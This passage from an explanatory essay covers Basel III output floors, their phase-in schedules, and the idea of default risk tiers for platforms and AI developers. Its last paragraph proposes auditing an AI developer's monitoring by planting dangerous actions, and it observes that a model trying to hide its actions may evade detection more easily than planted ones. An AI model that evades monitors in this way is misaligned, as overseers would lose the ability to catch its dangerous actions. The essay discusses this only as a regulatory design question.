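The output floor instead sets a minimum for the total. A bank calculates its RWA twice, once with its own models and once with the regulators' standard weights, and must use at least 72.5% of the standard figure. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of RWA under the standard calculation and €60 billion under its models. The floor is €72.5 billion, so the bank must hold €5.8 billion of capital at the 8% minimum instead of €4.8 billion. Lowering its modelled figure to €50 billion would not reduce the capital it must hold.

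A floor still leaves room for under-rating. If the same bank's true risk were €90 billion, the floored figure would still be €17.5 billion too low. A bank whose models gave €85 billion could still gain by lowering its estimates to the floor. Colliard predicts that stricter capital requirements make optimistic models more attractive, and a higher floor could have the same effect on banks that it doesn't yet constrain.

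The standard calculation can be wrong too, because a bank sorts its own assets into the regulators' categories. According to Grant Thornton's *RWA accuracy*, the ECB imposed penalties of €12.18 million in one case for two reporting breaches, one of which was misclassifying corporate exposures.

### Phase-in and delays

The Basel Committee agreed the output floor in 2017 and postponed it by a year during the pandemic. In 2025 the EU began phasing it in. The UK moved its start date several times, most recently to January 2027, partly to see what the US would do. The last row applies the EU's schedule to the bank above.

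| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU floor | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 72.5% |
| UK floor | None | None | 60% | 65% | 70% | 72.5% |
| Example bank's RWA in the EU | €60bn | €60bn | €60bn | €65bn | €70bn | €72.5bn |

In late 2026, the EU's floor therefore has no effect on a bank whose models cut its RWA by 40%. The EU has also weakened the floor for some loans until the end of 2032. Most loans to companies without an agency rating have a standard weight of 100%, but for the floor calculation a bank may use 65% if its own PD for the company is 0.5% or less. The floor therefore depends partly on the ratings whose effect it is supposed to limit. If €20 billion of the example bank's standard RWA came from loans that qualify, the exception would lower the standard total to €93 billion and the full floor to about €67.4 billion.

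The US has had a stricter rule for its largest banks. Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame Take Two* explains that these banks calculate their capital ratios under both the standard and the model-based approach, and the lower ratio counts. For the example bank, this works like a floor of 100%, so its model's €60 billion figure would not reduce its required capital. A 2023 proposal would have added an output floor of 72.5% to a new standard calculation, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

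In March 2026, the US agencies replaced that proposal. For banks with at least $700 billion in assets, the new version has a single calculation based on standard methods and ends the use of internal models for credit risk (Orrick, 2026). Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* notes that it also omits the output floor for market risk, and warns that other countries may loosen their own rules in response. Omitting the floor is easier to defend for trading than for loans, because supervisors can count exceptions. But the multiplier is a weak substitute for a floor if it does little more than take back a bank's savings.

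The March proposal set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The Federal Reserve Board scheduled its vote for 10 December (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

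### The objection from low-risk lending

Banks object that a floor can require as much capital for safe lending as for risky lending. Suppose a bank can lend €100 million to either of two companies without agency ratings, one with a PD of 0.1% and the other with a PD of 1%. Under the capital formula, the first loan adds about €30 million to RWA and the second about €92 million. Once the full floor applies to the bank's total, each adds €72.5 million. The riskier loan pays more interest and no longer needs more capital, so the bank has a reason to prefer it.

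The objection is sound for a bank whose ratings are right. The floor applies to the bank's total, so it may not affect a bank that also has enough riskier loans, but a bank that specializes in safe lending can't easily avoid it. If the low ratings are wrong, the floor may be close to the right risk weight for the loans. At the 0.53% default rate of the German loans with the lowest PDs, the formula gives a risk weight of about 71%, almost the same as the floor on an unrated company. That evidence comes from one country in a period that included a recession, so it doesn't show that loans rated as safe are generally this risky.

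### Default tiers for platforms and AI developers

Platforms and AI developers have no standard calculation on which to base an output floor. The closest equivalent would be a default tier that applies unless the company produces good evidence for a lower one. Rules for banks' trading desks already work this way. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, the bank must use the standard calculation for the whole desk. The test is lenient, since a desk whose 99% value-at-risk covers losses on only 95% of days would have 12 or fewer exceptions about half the time.

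A default tier would give companies a reason to collect evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a marketplace would have to spend €30 million a year to test its products, and that a default rating of "high" would require inspections costing €50 million. A marketplace with safe products would pay for the tests, because the results would justify a lower tier and save it €20 million. One with many unsafe products would gain nothing from testing and would have to carry out the inspections. Without a default, the second marketplace can save money by not checking its products, as Temu could have done before its €200 million fine.

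The Commission's preliminary findings on Temu's toys suggest that a high rating alone may change little, so the default would have to come with safeguards. A rule setting a minimum inspection rate for toys would apply whatever tier the company chose.

The DSA contains a few duties that apply however low a platform rates its own risk. Platforms can't target advertising at minors by profiling them. Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Marketplaces must make reasonable efforts to check products at random against official databases of illegal goods, though they don't have to buy or test anything. The Commission's guidelines on minors recommend age verification for pornography sites because of their content, so a low self-rating wouldn't excuse a site like Pornhub, but the guidelines aren't binding. For most systemic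 risks, the DSA sets neither a default tier nor a minimum safeguard.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a default, because a model above its training threshold counts as having systemic risk unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. But this only determines whether the developer must assess the model's risks, not which tier it must assign to them. In California, SB 53 requires developers to follow the safeguards in their own frameworks but sets no minimum. The state's November recommendations for baseline standards could become a floor, depending on what the standards require.

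Some developers have voluntarily defaulted to the higher tier, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with the models it classified as "High" as a precaution. A binding rule could count a saturated test, one that can no longer detect the dangerous ability, against the lower tier, much as the Basel rules count a missing day of data against a bank. This would avoid relying on a staff survey, but until someone builds a harder test, it could impose expensive safeguards on models that don't need them.

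Regulators could also copy the count of exceptions. If a marketplace claimed that no more than 1% of its toys were unsafe, a regulator could buy 250 at random and require more inspections if five or more were unsafe. If the true rate were 3%, the sample would include at least five unsafe toys about 87% of the time. An AI developer that claimed its monitoring caught 99% of dangerous actions could face the same test, with outside testers planting 250 such actions and counting the misses. However, planted actions may be easier to catch than those of a model that is trying to hide, so passing would be weaker evidence for the developer's claim than for the marketplace's.
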